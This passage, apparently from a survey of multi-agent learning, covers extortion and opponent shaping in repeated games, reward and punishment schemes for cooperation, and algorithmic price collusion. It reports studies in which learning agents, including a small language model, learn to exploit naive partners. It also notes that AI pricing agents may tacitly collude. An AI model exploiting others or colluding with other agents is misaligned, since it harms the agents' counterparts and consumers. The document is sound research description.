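A shaper can often earn more from a naive learner by *extortion* than by fair cooperation. As *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* explains, Press and Dyson discovered that one player in the repeated prisoner's dilemma can enforce a linear relation between the two players' long-run payoffs, whatever the other does. Suppose an extorter wants its gain over the mutual defection payoff of 1 to be three times its victim's:

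s₁ − 1 = 3(s₂ − 1).

The number 3 is the *extortion factor*. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, this strategy enforces the relation:

| Last round | Share of such rounds | Chance that the extorter cooperates next |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | w | 22/26 |
| Only the extorter cooperated | x | 13/26 |
| Only the victim cooperated | y | 7/26 |
| Both defected | z | 0 |

In the long run, the extorter's rate of cooperation is the same from one round to the next, so

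w + x = (22w + 13x + 7y)/26, or 4w + 13x = 7y.

Working out the payoffs from the same shares gives

(s₁ − 1) − 3(s₂ − 1) = (2 − 6)w + (−1 − 12)x + (4 + 3)y = −4w − 13x + 7y,

which is zero by the previous line.

The victim can raise its payoff only by raising the extorter's three times as much, and it does best by always cooperating. Then only w and y are above zero, with 4w = 7y, so both cooperate in 7/11 of rounds and the extorter alone defects in the other 4/11. The extorter earns (7 × 3 + 4 × 5)/11, or about 3.73, and the victim earns 21/11, or about 1.91. The victim would earn only 1 by always defecting, so a naive learner learns to cooperate despite the extortion.

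A victim that refuses to cooperate lowers its own payoff by 0.91 per round and the extorter's by 2.73, so it can put pressure on an extorter that is also learning. *Outlearning extortioners* studies such "unbending" strategies as a way to bring about fairness. People do not always hold out against extortion. In the laboratory experiments of *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, people played against computer programs, and extortionate programs earned more than generous ones when the games were long enough and the players knew they faced a computer. More than half of the extortionate programs averaged more than they would have earned from mutual cooperation.

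### From mutual extortion to cooperation

Two extorters with a factor of 3 cannot both succeed. Each requires its own gain to be three times the other's, so both gains must be zero and each earns 1. Either could earn 1.91 by always cooperating, so if both keep learning, each has a reason to cooperate more.

Meulemans and colleagues found this pattern in the prisoner's dilemma. Agents trained against naive learners learned to extort them, and two such agents trained against each other then learned to cooperate. A group of only shapers could not escape mutual defection, because none of them could observe a naive learner responding to incentives. Mixed groups did learn to cooperate, because playing against naive learners moved the shapers from defection towards extortion, and playing against one another moved them from extortion towards cooperation.

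The same explanation fits LOLA. A LOLA agent simulates a naive learner that starts from its partner's current policy. After one or a few simulated updates, that learner still resembles the real partner, which is itself an extorter, and the pair cooperates. The resemblance fades after many updates. In Meulemans and colleagues' tests, LOLA agents that looked ahead by up to 20 updates tried to extort each other, and both earned little.

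Weis and colleagues obtained cooperation without a separate class of naive learners. Their agents played half of their 100-round games against another learner and half against a random fixed strategy, without knowing which they faced. The payoffs were 2, 1, 0 and −1. Each fixed strategy consisted of five random probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The agents learned with either a standard actor-critic method (A2C) or a new method (PPI), which predicts how the game will continue and simulates 15 rounds ahead before acting. The main results come from ten runs with different random seeds.

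These agents adapt at two speeds. Within a game, they adjust to what they have just seen without any change to their weights, which is in-context learning. Between games, training changes their weights. The team argues that in-context learning makes an agent open to shaping, just as a naive learner is, and tested each step separately:

1. Agents trained only against random fixed strategies learned to identify an opponent during the game and respond with whatever paid best.
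2. The team froze one of these agents and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it.
3. Two extorters then trained against each other. Each pushed the other to cooperate more within a game, and the weight updates reinforced the change.

This argument also explains why the two changes led back to mutual defection. Agents that knew whom they faced no longer had to infer it during play, and training only with another learner gave agents little incentive to adapt to unfamiliar opponents. For PPI, however, removing the fixed strategies also meant replacing the initial training data with random play, so this test changed two things at once.

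The individual steps were less reliable than the combined result. In step 2, the PPI extorter earned about 0.9 per round, less than the 1 from mutual cooperation, while the A2C extorter earned about 1.25. In step 3, some pairs of A2C agents moved towards cooperation but later fell back to mutual defection.

The argument also depends on the extorters continuing to learn from each other. In Lee and colleagues' tournament, M-FOS and SHAPER had trained only against naive learners and played using that training alone. When they played each other in the prisoner's dilemma, they earned 1.42 and 1.35 per round, not far above the 1 from mutual defection. In chicken, where each earns 3 if both swerve, they mostly crashed and earned 0.06 and 0.26.

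### More players and larger games

Nearly all of this evidence comes from two-player games. Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, explain that with two players, an agent knows who defected and can punish that player alone. In a group, it may not know who defected or be able to punish only the defector. *Friendly-rivalry solution to the iterated n-person public-goods game* adds that a single player has very limited control over many others.

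The Advantage Alignment rule applies to any number of agents, but it has the same difficulty. H measures how well the agent itself has been doing and is the same whichever partner caused a loss. If one partner out of ten defects and H turns negative, the agent learns to act against the interests of all ten.

Noise can undermine reciprocity even between two players. *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* (2026) studied agents that infer the other player's intentions from its actions. When both players did this, an accidental defection could start a cycle of retaliation that ended in lasting hostility. When such an agent played against tit-for-tat, the disruption was temporary, because tit-for-tat holds no beliefs about the other player that an accident could distort.

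Results in larger environments are mixed. Meulemans and colleagues tested a two-player version of Clean Up, the river-cleaning game from the previous section, in which agents can also freeze each other with a beam. COALA-PG agents trained in a mixed group shared the cleaning more evenly and used the beam less than agents trained with other methods. But naive learners starting from scratch would have learned this game too slowly to be useful, so the team had to prepare them differently.

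Lee and colleagues' own method, DUOS, learns a rule for updating an agent's policy from that agent's experience alone. It ranked first in their prisoner's dilemma tournament but third of five in the Coin Game, where it had learned nothing more than an ordinary policy gradient method. The team thinks the rule's form was too restrictive to allow shaping there.

Morri and colleagues take a simpler approach that does not model the partner's learning. Their agent predicts how its partner will respond to each action and estimates how much it would value the outcome in the partner's place. It learns a cooperative policy by adding this estimate to its own value and an adversarial policy by subtracting it, then switches between the two based on how the partner behaves. Even with its training frozen, a single such agent led standard learners to cooperate when they would otherwise have defected. The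 method works only if both agents have the same actions and similar incentives, and the team has not yet extended it beyond two players.

### Shaping between language models

In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) tested whether one language model can shape another's training, using a method they call ShapeLLM. Both agents were copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from 2024, and chose each action by producing a single token. Each trial had five parallel games, each with five episodes of 20 rounds. The naive learner updated its weights after every episode, while the shaper updated only after the whole trial. The shaper's prompt contained the last round's actions and a count of every outcome so far.

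In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, two naive learners ended in mutual defection and earned 1 each. When a shaper played a naive learner, the shaper earned 3.96 and the naive learner 0.10. Results were similar whether the other model initially cooperated about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time. Giving a naive learner a summary of the current episode did not produce the same effect, so the extra information alone does not explain the shaper's advantage. The shaper also won almost every round of matching pennies and consistently forced its partner to swerve in chicken.

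Shaping also helped both models in a stag hunt. Two naive learners usually ended up hunting hare and averaged 1.30 each, but when one was a shaper, both hunted stag and earned 3.96. The shaper needed no special reward for this, because hunting stag together was the best outcome for it too.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper learned to cooperate only after the researchers changed its reward. When they raised its payoff for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6, it earned 5.88 and the other model earned 2.86. Rewarding the shaper with the sum of both payoffs worked less well, because in the resulting equilibrium the shaper cooperated while the other model defected.

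These results come from one small model in games with two actions. Larger models that can negotiate in ordinary language might be better at resisting shaping or at shaping others. The risk applies most directly to models that keep training on data from their interactions, since another party can influence that data without access to the model.

### Who gains from shaping?

In each of the following results, a shaper plays the prisoner's dilemma against a naive learner. The payoffs come from Foerster and colleagues, the extortion example, Lee and colleagues' tournament, and Garcia Segura and colleagues.

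| Shaper | Payoff for mutual defection | Payoff for mutual cooperation | Shaper earns | Naive learner earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOLA | −2 | −1 | −1.28 | −1.54 |
| Extorter, factor 3 | 1 | 3 | 3.73 | 1.91 |
| M-FOS | 1 | 3 | 3.88 | 1.08 |
| DUOS | 1 | 3 | 3.96 | 0.90 |
| ShapeLLM | 1 | 3 | 3.96 | 0.10 |

The naive learner earns more than it would under mutual defection in the first three rows, and less in the last two. Social welfare, the sum of the two payoffs, does not show this difference. With ShapeLLM it is 4.06, about twice the total from mutual defection, even though the naive learner earns almost nothing.

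An agent that always defects earns at least 1 in the last four games, so no shaper can hold a fully adapted partner below that. DUOS and ShapeLLM can hold their partners below 1 because those partners learn too slowly. ShapeLLM's shaper first cut its own cooperation sharply, then held it steady to keep its partner cooperating, and finally withdrew most of the rest. Lee and colleagues tested this with DUOS. By the end of training, the naive learner cooperated in 92.9% of rounds. When DUOS used its final policy from the start and never changed it, the naive learner cooperated in only 14.1%. A faster learner could probably avoid the worst losses, but ordinary extortion would still work, since giving in to it is the victim's best response.

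Whether shaping leads to cooperation depends largely on the partners a shaper trains with. M-FOS exploits naive learners if it trains only against them, but Lu and colleagues got two M-FOS agents to cooperate by gradually replacing the naive learners with another M-FOS agent. DUOS also cooperates with copies of itself in 93.4% of rounds. But when it trained against a copy, each agent was trained to maximize the average of their two payoffs, so this is not evidence that purely selfish shapers will cooperate.

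Developers choose an agent's training partners, and they may prefer an agent that exploits others. In the tournament, M-FOS earned 3.88 per round against a naive learner, compared with 3 for mutual cooperation. A developer who expects an agent to meet mostly naive learners therefore has a reason to train it to exploit them.

Training against exploiters offers some protection. Lee and colleagues repeatedly trained new opponents to beat DUOS and added them to its training. In matching pennies, this cut the amount an exploiter could gain per round from 0.376 to 0.144. In the prisoner's dilemma, it made no clear difference to DUOS's tournament score.

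## Which rewards and rules make learners cooperate?

Opponent shaping works within the rewards of the game. A more direct way to get learners to cooperate is to change the rewards. A designer can do this before training, or the agents can pay, fine or make contracts with one another. Under several such schemes, one agent would receive the following in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, if both agents follow the scheme:

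| Scheme | Both cooperate | It cooperates alone | It defects alone | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Add 0.7 times the other's payoff | 5.1 | 3.5 | 5 | 1.7 |
| Subtract half of any lead over the other | 3 | 0 | 2.5 | 1 |
| A lone cooperator spends 1 to fine the defector 2.5 | 3 | −1 | 2.5 | 1 |
| A lone defector and its victim swap payoffs | 3 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| A lone defector pays the cooperator 2.5 | 3 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1 |

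All five schemes make cooperating the better reply to a cooperator. But if a scheme only takes away part of an agent's lead over the other, or only lets a lone cooperator give up some reward to fine the defector, defecting is still the better reply to a defector. The game is then a stag hunt, and two agents that start by defecting may never switch to cooperating.

### Mixing in others' rewards

If each agent learns from its own payoff plus w times the other's, cooperating is the better reply to a defector when w is above 1/4, and to a cooperator when w is above 2/3, as explained earlier. Between these two values, each agent does best by doing the opposite of the other, as in the game of chicken. One agent then defects and earns 5 while the other cooperates and earns 0. Moderate altruism can therefore raise total welfare from 2 under mutual defection to 5, but leave the cooperator worse off.

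Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, call the smallest weight that makes a welfare-maximising outcome an equilibrium the game's *altruism level*, which is 2/3 here. They also tested an objective that takes the distribution of rewards into account. Each agent i maximises

log Vᵢ + w Σ log Vⱼ,

where V is an agent's expected return and the sum runs over the other agents. With logarithms, doubling a poor agent's return counts as much as doubling a rich one's. At w = 1 this is *proportional fairness*, an idea from telecommunications.

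Seven agents then learned Clean Up, the game in which apples grow only if someone cleans the river. When all of them maximised total welfare, only two learned to harvest. The group ate about 40 apples per episode, with a Gini coefficient near 0.8 (0 when everyone gets the same, close to 1 when one agent gets everything). With proportional fairness, all seven ate similar amounts, and the group ate about 120 apples per episode.

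The agents trained for total welfare had a low total because they failed to learn the best policies, not because fairness is a better goal for raising the total. Those policies would have yielded at least as many apples as any other group ate. Xu and colleagues blame the weak learning signal that comes with a shared reward. Consistent with this, a weight of 0.7 on the others worked better than a weight of 1, while at 0.2 the agents cleaned too little.

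The logarithm also requires positive payoffs, so a designer would first have to add a constant to every payoff in the prisoner's dilemma. The threshold w at which mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium rises from 0.29 when the constant is 1 to 0.55 when it is 10.

### Guilt and envy

In *inequity aversion*, an agent loses reward when its results differ from those of others. The formula comes from behavioural economics:

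uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0),

where N is the number of agents and the sums run over the others. The α term acts like envy and the β term like guilt. In the prisoner's dilemma, a lone defector is ahead by 5 and receives 5 − 5β, so cooperating with a cooperator is at least as good once β reaches 0.4. Envy only makes cooperating alone even worse.

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, adapted the formula to Markov games, where agents earn their rewards at different times. They replaced each reward in the comparison with a running total that fades:

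eⱼ(t) = γλ eⱼ(t − 1) + rⱼ(t).

If γλ is 0.9, a steady lead of 5 per step builds up to 50, so even a β of 0.05 takes away 2.5 per step. The team got its best results with β at 0.05 and α at 5.

Hughes and colleagues tested two forms of inequity aversion, guilt and envy, in groups of five agents and found that they helped in different games. Guilty agents did well in Clean Up, where two of the five regularly cleaned the river. Envy did not help there, but it did in Harvest, where apples stop growing back if agents take too many. Agents could fine one another with a beam that reduced the user's reward by 1 and the target's by 50, and one envious agent was enough to keep the harvest sustainable. However, the fines cancelled much of the reward from the extra apples. When the researchers delayed the guilt or envy signal, the benefit disappeared. They conclude that inequity aversion works as an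 early warning, because it penalises overuse immediately instead of when the apples run out.

Guilt led to cooperation only when most of the group had it, and Hughes and colleagues describe their guilty agents as "quite exploitable". The method also requires every agent to see everyone's running total of rewards at every step.

### Unequal agents

Comparing raw rewards makes sense only if the agents have similar opportunities. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two prisoners, one of whom has a previous conviction that adds five years to any sentence. If the prisoner with the conviction betrays his partner, he serves five years and the partner serves three, so by raw comparison the betrayer has cause to envy his partner.

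The team trained ten agents in Harvest, five earning 0.5 per apple and five earning 1.5. With inequity aversion, the low earners fell behind, received heavy penalties and stopped moving, and the high earners took the remaining apples. A related method, *social value orientation*, penalises an agent when the ratio between its own reward and the others' average departs from a target, in this case equality. Under this method, both groups fired their beams equally often, but the beams hit high earners more often. The fairness term rewarded these attacks because knocking a high earner out of the game narrows the gap in rewards.

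Demir and colleagues made three changes. First, they rescaled each agent's running total to its own range,

(e − e_min) / (e_max − e_min),

which puts the betrayer at 1 and his partner at 0. Second, they gave each agent its own weight on the fairness term, so that a designer can hold agents with more influence to a higher standard. Third, agents compared themselves directly only with those they could see, and passed on their latest estimates of the rest. Low earners then stopped singling out high earners, and both types harvested more sustainably. No agent needed constant access to everyone's rewards.

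The designer still has to choose the weights. The range also comes from what the agent has experienced so far, so an agent that has never done well could appear near the top of its range.

### Cooperation that survives disruption

A group may cooperate in normal conditions and fall apart after a shock. Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano (2026), in *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas*, learned a reward function from examples of good and bad responses to disruption:

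1. Two agents acted at random around a tree with 16 apples for 500 episodes of 1,000 steps. Halfway through each episode, the program removed some apples.
2. The program scored each episode by comparing it with an undisrupted one on consumption, remaining apples, inequality and the wait between meals.
3. It fitted a reward function R so that episodes with higher scores had higher total R, by a set margin.
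4. New agents trained with PPO on R plus a reward for their own apples.

The test ran for up to 5,000 steps and included three disruptions: a loss of apples, a period of slower regrowth and 150 steps in which one agent moved at random. Agents trained with the combined reward ate the last apple in 13.2% of episodes, far less often than the baselines, and also ate more apples in total. In a larger game with four agents, they ate the last apple in 6 of 50 episodes, compared with 25 for ordinary PPO agents, and averaged 22.9 apples instead of 16.7. Their average resilience score was 0.89, compared with 0.81 for the PPO agents, but the difference was not statistically significant.

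Some of the learned reward functions produced high resilience scores because the agents hardly ate, so the team also selected for high consumption. The reward function they chose used six hand-designed features, such as the distance to the nearest apple. Scoring resilience also requires the full state of the game and the time of the disruption, which a designer has in a simulation but often not in the field. Since the baseline agents earned reward only for eating, the comparison doesn't show how much of the benefit came from preparing for disruption and how much from any reward for restraint.

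### Paying others to cooperate

The schemes described so far suit a designer who controls every agent, such as a company with a fleet of robots or a routing service that sends some cars on slower roads for the benefit of the rest. Separate owners have no reason to adopt them. Suppose two owners each choose between a selfish agent and a fully altruistic one (w = 1) for the prisoner's dilemma. Two altruistic agents earn 3 each and two selfish agents earn 1 each, but a selfish agent earns 5 against an altruistic one, which earns 0. The owners therefore face the same dilemma the altruistic rewards were meant to remove.

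Payments give a selfish agent a reason to help. Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, gave each agent a second network that decides how much to pay each of the others after seeing what they did. Their method, LIO, repeats four steps:

1. The agents play an episode and receive the game's rewards plus any payments.
2. Each agent updates its policy using this total.
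3. The agents play another episode with their new policies.
4. Each payer adjusts its payment network to increase its own reward from the game in the second episode, minus a weighted cost for what it paid in the first.

If ηᵢ stands for the parameters of agent i's payment network and θ′ⱼ for agent j's updated policy, the gradient of the payer's return is

Σ (∇θ′ⱼ with respect to ηᵢ)ᵀ (∇Jᵢ with respect to θ′ⱼ),

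summed over the other agents j. The first factor measures how the payments changed what agent j learned, and the second how that change affected the payer. LIO is thus opponent shaping by payment.

The team tested LIO in Escape Room, where an agent gets 10 for leaving through a door that opens only while others pull a lever, and each agent pulling the lever loses 1. Over 20 runs, LIO agents came close to the best possible totals, which are 9 for two agents and 8 for three. Ordinary policy gradient agents ended with negative totals. Agents that could reward others as one more ordinary action sometimes succeeded, but their results varied widely, because giving a reward benefits the giver only in later episodes, once the recipient has learned from it. In Clean Up, one LIO agent cleaned while the other collected nearly all the apples and rewarded the cleaner.

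However, the penalty for giving rewards had a weight of zero in the prisoner's dilemma and 0.0001 in Clean Up, so the rewards were mostly new rather than transferred from the giver. Yang and colleagues explain that a high weight drives the rewards to zero before agents have learned what they can achieve with them. LIO also requires knowledge or estimates of the other agents' observations, actions and rewards, and the assumption that they learn by reinforcement. Agents can also use these rewards to exploit others. In the prisoner's dilemma, a LIO agent rewarded an ordinary learner for cooperating and then defected.

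### When the rewards change

A fixed payment that is large enough to make agents cooperate may become too small if the payoffs change. In a method called MATE, cooperating agents exchange tokens of a fixed value x, and cooperation is the best reply if x is at least P − S and at least (T − R)/3. With T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, x = 1 is enough. If every payoff rises tenfold, the dilemma is the same but x must be at least 10.

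*Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* introduces DRIVE, a method that replaces fixed incentives with differences in reward. An agent that does at least as well as it expected reports its reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour replies with its own average reward minus the reported one. The first agent adds the reply to its reward, and the neighbour subtracts it from its own. If a defector reports 5 to a victim that has averaged 0, the reply is −5, so the defector ends up with 0 and the victim with 5, which is the swap in the table. This swap makes cooperation the better choice whatever the other agent does, and multiplying all payoffs by the same positive number or adding a constant to them doesn't change that.

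In the experiments, rewards grew steadily, jumped in steps, decayed towards zero or rose and fell. DRIVE agents kept cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma, the Coin Game and a 12-agent harvest game, apart from short dips when the rewards were close to zero. MATE agents cooperated much less in nearly every case. LIO worked only in a four-player Coin Game, and inequity aversion never did better than ordinary learning in the Coin Game.

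DRIVE relies on honest reports. An agent that hides a high reward can escape the penalty for a while, and a false reply can penalise an agent that did nothing wrong. An owner whose agent benefits from defecting has a reason to alter the reports, and if nobody follows the protocol, the agents learn independently.

### Punishment

Punishment doesn't require the target's consent, but someone has to carry it out. In the earlier shared-pot game, with five agents and a multiplier of 3, a contributor gets back 0.6 of the 1 it pays in and so loses 0.4. If each of the other four agents fines a non-contributor δ, contributing gives the higher payoff when 4δ exceeds 0.4, so a fine of just over 0.1 from each is enough.

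If fining also reduces the punisher's own reward, agents can free-ride on punishment as well as on contributions. At δ = 0.2, three fines are enough to deter a defector, so each of the four potential punishers would rather let the others punish. If two of them hold back, the remaining two fines only equal the 0.4 gained by not contributing, which is not enough to deter defection.

Paying agents a bonus for punishing can backfire. Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, tested a method of this kind in the Coin Game. Both agents learned to punish every action, and neither learned to collect coins. The team's own method, APC, uses a rule to decide when to punish and how severely:

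1. A network learns which of another agent's actions would most reduce the punisher's reward, and gives each action a probability σ(a).
2. An action counts as defection if σ(a) is higher than it would be if all actions were equally likely.
3. The severity of the punishment is σ(a) divided by the highest σ for any action. The program multiplies both the fine and the punisher's cost by this number.
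4. The chance of punishing is 1 minus the share of past periods in which punishment failed to reduce defection.

In a version of the pot game that allowed partial contributions, the severity was 1 for contributing nothing, 0.79 for contributing 0.1, 0.70 for contributing 0.2 and 0 for contributing in full. In the standard version, everyone contributed if the fine was at least 0.3, at every tested punishment cost up to 1.4. With a fine of 0.2, everyone contributed only if the cost was 0.4 or less.

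APC also performed well in four grid games. In the Coin Game, the agents' total reward was 24.6, but it was only 0.01 when the network in step 1 was untrained, so identifying the harmful actions was essential. Adjusting the chance of punishing made almost no difference when all agents used APC, since they soon stopped defecting, but it reduced the reward lost to punishing when opponents always defected.

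This does not solve the free-riding problem. The rule in steps 1 to 4, rather than their policies, makes APC agents keep punishing. An owner who removed the rule would give up no reward to punish others and would still benefit from their punishments. Tang and colleagues also set the size of the fine by hand for each game to offset the gain from defecting, so someone must know that gain in advance and update the fine if rewards change.

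### Binding contracts

Separate owners have more reason to accept a contract, because each can refuse one that would leave it worse off. *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) adds contracts to Markov games. One agent proposes a rule for transferring reward between agents, which can depend on the state and on everyone's actions. The transfers must sum to zero, and any agent can veto the proposal. If all accept, the transfers apply for the rest of the game, but the agents can still choose their own actions.

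With the payoffs used here, the contract could require a lone defector to transfer 2.5 to the cooperator. Each agent then gets 2.5 if only one defects, so cooperating is better whether the other agent cooperates (3 instead of 2.5) or defects (2.5 instead of 1). Both agents should accept the contract, since each would get 3 with it and 1 without it. Voluntary gifts don't have this effect, because an agent gains nothing by giving reward away after the other has acted, so its promise of a gift is not credible.

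Christoffersen and colleagues proved that if all agents see the full state and the range of possible contracts is wide enough, every equilibrium without empty threats maximises total welfare. They then trained groups of two, four and eight agents on games that included Clean Up, Harvest and a traffic merge. In complex games such as Clean Up and Harvest, their training method for contracts did about as well as, or better than, a single controller that chose every agent's actions. An optimal controller would do at least as well as agents using contracts, so the trained controllers had evidently not found the best policies in the training time available.

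The theorem guarantees the highest total reward but not a fair division of it. A proposer can add a fee for signing. In the prisoner's dilemma, the proposer can charge 2, which gives it 5 and leaves the other agent with 1, the same as that agent would earn without a contract. In equilibrium, the proposer always uses the fee to take the entire gain.

A contract also needs a way to identify who broke its terms, either by observing every action or from changes in the state that reveal it. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) points out that contracts over joint actions can be laborious to write, because they may need terms for every combination of actions in every state. It favours agreements that transfer rewards without prescribing behaviour. Christoffersen and colleagues argue that a selfish agent would never sign a contract that obliged it to clean the river without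 rewarding it for the work.

In these models, the program changes the rewards automatically and nobody can break a contract. Between real firms, someone would have to measure what each agent did and collect the payments. Some contracts should not be enforceable. For example, the two petrol stations from the first section could use the same 2.5 transfer to keep their prices high, though competition law would normally forbid it.

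## Do learning agents collude when they should compete?

Two firms that sign a contract to keep prices high usually break competition law. Learning agents might reach the same prices with no contract, no messages and no instruction to cooperate. This would be collusion in the sense of the first section. Pricing is the case that researchers have studied most. (A later section covers another, in which language models wave through each other's work.)

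### A market with two sellers

The usual test is a repeated duopoly. Two firms sell similar products, set their prices at the same moment in each period, see what the other charged, and repeat. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, used a standard model of demand in which firm i sells

qᵢ = exp((2 − pᵢ)/0.25) / [exp((2 − p₁)/0.25) + exp((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1].

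Here p₁ and p₂ are the two prices, and the 1 stands for customers who buy nothing. Each unit costs 1 to make, so firm i's profit is (pᵢ − 1)qᵢ. If the firms met only once, both would charge about 1.47 at the Nash equilibrium and earn 0.2229 each. A monopolist that owned both products would charge about 1.93 and earn 0.3375 on each.

The *profit gain* places an outcome between these two points:

Δ = (observed profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

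If both firms charge 1.77, each earns 0.3210, and the profit gain is (0.3210 − 0.2229)/(0.3375 − 0.2229), or about 0.86. Some researchers use prices instead of profits in the same formula, which gives about 0.66. The price measure is lower because profits change little near the monopoly price, so firms can earn most of the monopoly profit at prices well below the monopoly level.

### Retaliation in simulated markets

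Calvano and colleagues put two independent Q-learners in this market. Each agent chose from 15 prices between 1.43 and 1.97, and its state was the pair of prices the two firms had set in the previous period. That makes 225 states with 15 actions each, or 3,375 value estimates per agent. The discount factor was 0.95. The agents began by choosing at random and did so less often over time. In the main experiment, an agent picked a random price 67% of the time after 100,000 periods and about 2% after a million.

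A session ended when neither agent's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods. This took between about 400,000 periods and several million, depending on how much the agents explored. The team ran 1,000 sessions for each of 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration rate, and the average profit gain was between 70% and 90% for every combination. It was 85% in the main experiment, but fell to 64% with three firms, 56% with four, and below 60% when a firm entered and left the market at random. When one firm's costs were a quarter of the other's, it was 71%.

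High prices alone don't prove collusion, since the agents might have failed to learn that undercutting is profitable. Calvano and colleagues therefore looked for retaliation, which can sustain cooperation among patient agents in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They first tested whether the high profits depended on memory and patience, which retaliation requires. Agents with no memory of past prices earned little more than the competitive profit. When the team made agents value future profits less by lowering the discount factor to 0.35, the profit gain dropped to 16%.

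The team next forced one agent in each trained pair to cut its price for a single period. When both had been charging 1.78, the other agent responded by cutting its own price by about 13%, to roughly 1.54. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. The forced cut lowered the first agent's discounted profits by 3–4% on average and was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. After a small forced cut, both agents charged even less than the forced price. The team argues that this further drop makes sense as punishment but would be odd in a system that merely drifts back to its resting point.

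### Years of learning

One objection is that the agents learn too slowly. With one middling choice of settings, they took an average of 850,000 periods, which is about eight years if they set a new price every five minutes and 97 years if they set one every hour. *Artificial Collusion*, by den Boer and colleagues, concludes that Q-learners find collusive equilibria only on timescales too long to matter to a firm.

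The same paper notes that the experiments assume both firms commit to the same algorithm, start it at the same moment, and give it the same settings and list of prices. The firms also keep using it even though the first alternative pricing rule the researchers tried did better. Firms would probably have to talk to one another to arrange all this, which would make them an ordinary cartel. Den Boer and colleagues see no reason yet for competition agencies to be very suspicious of pricing algorithms, unless firms use them to carry out an agreement or program them to collude.

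Calvano and colleagues had anticipated part of this. Their agents began to raise prices long before they finished learning, and firms could train an algorithm in simulation before using it. *Algorithmic collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2023), a reply to critics, also cites work by Frick in which actor-critic agents learned to collude much sooner than Q-learners. The objection about identical algorithms is harder to answer. The 2020 experiments varied the firms' costs and demand, but the team left markets with different kinds of learner mostly to future research.

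### Prices that nobody tries to undercut

A second objection is that the agents explore badly. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2023), in *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing*, studied two sellers of identical goods that cost 2 to supply. Customers buy from the cheaper seller at any price up to 10, and the sellers split the market if they charge the same price. The agents had no memory and gave no weight to future profits, so retaliation was impossible.

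Suppose both agents charge 8. Each sells to half the market and earns (8 − 2)/2 = 3. An agent that charged 7.90 would sell to everyone and earn 5.90. But an ordinary Q-learner updates only the estimate for the price it has just charged. Its estimate for 7.90 may date from a time when the rival was charging less and the agent sold nothing. If that estimate is below 3, the agent never tries 7.90 again, and both prices stay at 8.

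Asker and colleagues call this *asynchronous* learning. A *synchronous* learner also works out what it would have earned at every other price, and updates all its estimates together. Across 100 simulations, synchronous learners always settled on 2.13, a competitive price, after roughly 105 periods. Asynchronous learners settled on prices between 5.06 and 10, with a median of 8.34. With five sellers, the problem largely disappeared.

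Synchronous learning requires a model of demand, which a firm may lack. But the team found that building in only the knowledge that customers buy less at higher prices lowered prices far more effectively than adding random experiments did. A firm that invests in its pricing software would probably include at least that knowledge.

In a 2023 reply, Calvano and colleagues attribute Asker and colleagues' result to the agents' starting estimates, which were set above any possible profit so that each price looked attractive until the agent had tried it. Calvano and colleagues simulated a similar market with a cost of 1 and a maximum price of 2. Agents without memory that started from neutral estimates and explored at random almost always settled at about 1.07, the lowest available price above cost. Patient agents that remembered the last period's prices earned more than 80% of the monopoly profit.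 On this evidence, Q-learners that explore properly charge high prices only where retaliation is possible.

That doesn't show how much of the price increase is due to retaliation. When Asker and colleagues used agents that remembered past prices and valued future profits, synchronous learners also set prices above the competitive level, though well below those of asynchronous learners. The team compared these results with those of agents that could not react to past prices, and attributes a significant part of the increase to something other than retaliation. Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reach a similar conclusion about a different market, where algorithms decide when to charge and discharge batteries. They attribute the seemingly collusive results to imperfect exploration, and suggest that a regulator could improve outcomes by intervening while the agents learn.

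### A closer look at the punishment

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the forced price cut on 1,024 newly trained pairs, with learning switched off, and again found a price war followed by recovery. On average, the cut immediately brought the cheater 0.035 of extra profit but cost it 0.208 in later periods. The cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs.

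They then forced one agent to *raise* its price to the monopoly level. In 960 pairs, the rival again dropped its price, to about 1.51 on average, before both recovered. An agent trying to protect high prices would have little reason to punish an increase. Epivent and Lambin had reported the same effect earlier. In their 2023 reply, Calvano and colleagues concede that it is puzzling, but note that grim trigger, the textbook retaliation strategy, punishes any departure from the agreed price, including an increase.

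The recovery may also be weak evidence of strategy. In 89% of the new pairs, all 225 possible starting points led back to the same prices or the same repeating cycle, so the agents would have recovered from any disturbance. Calvano and colleagues reported a similar figure, 92%, in 2020, and took it as a sign that the agents had learned to restart cooperation. Yet pairs of randomly filled value tables also returned to their starting prices 70% of the time, though they took almost three times as long.

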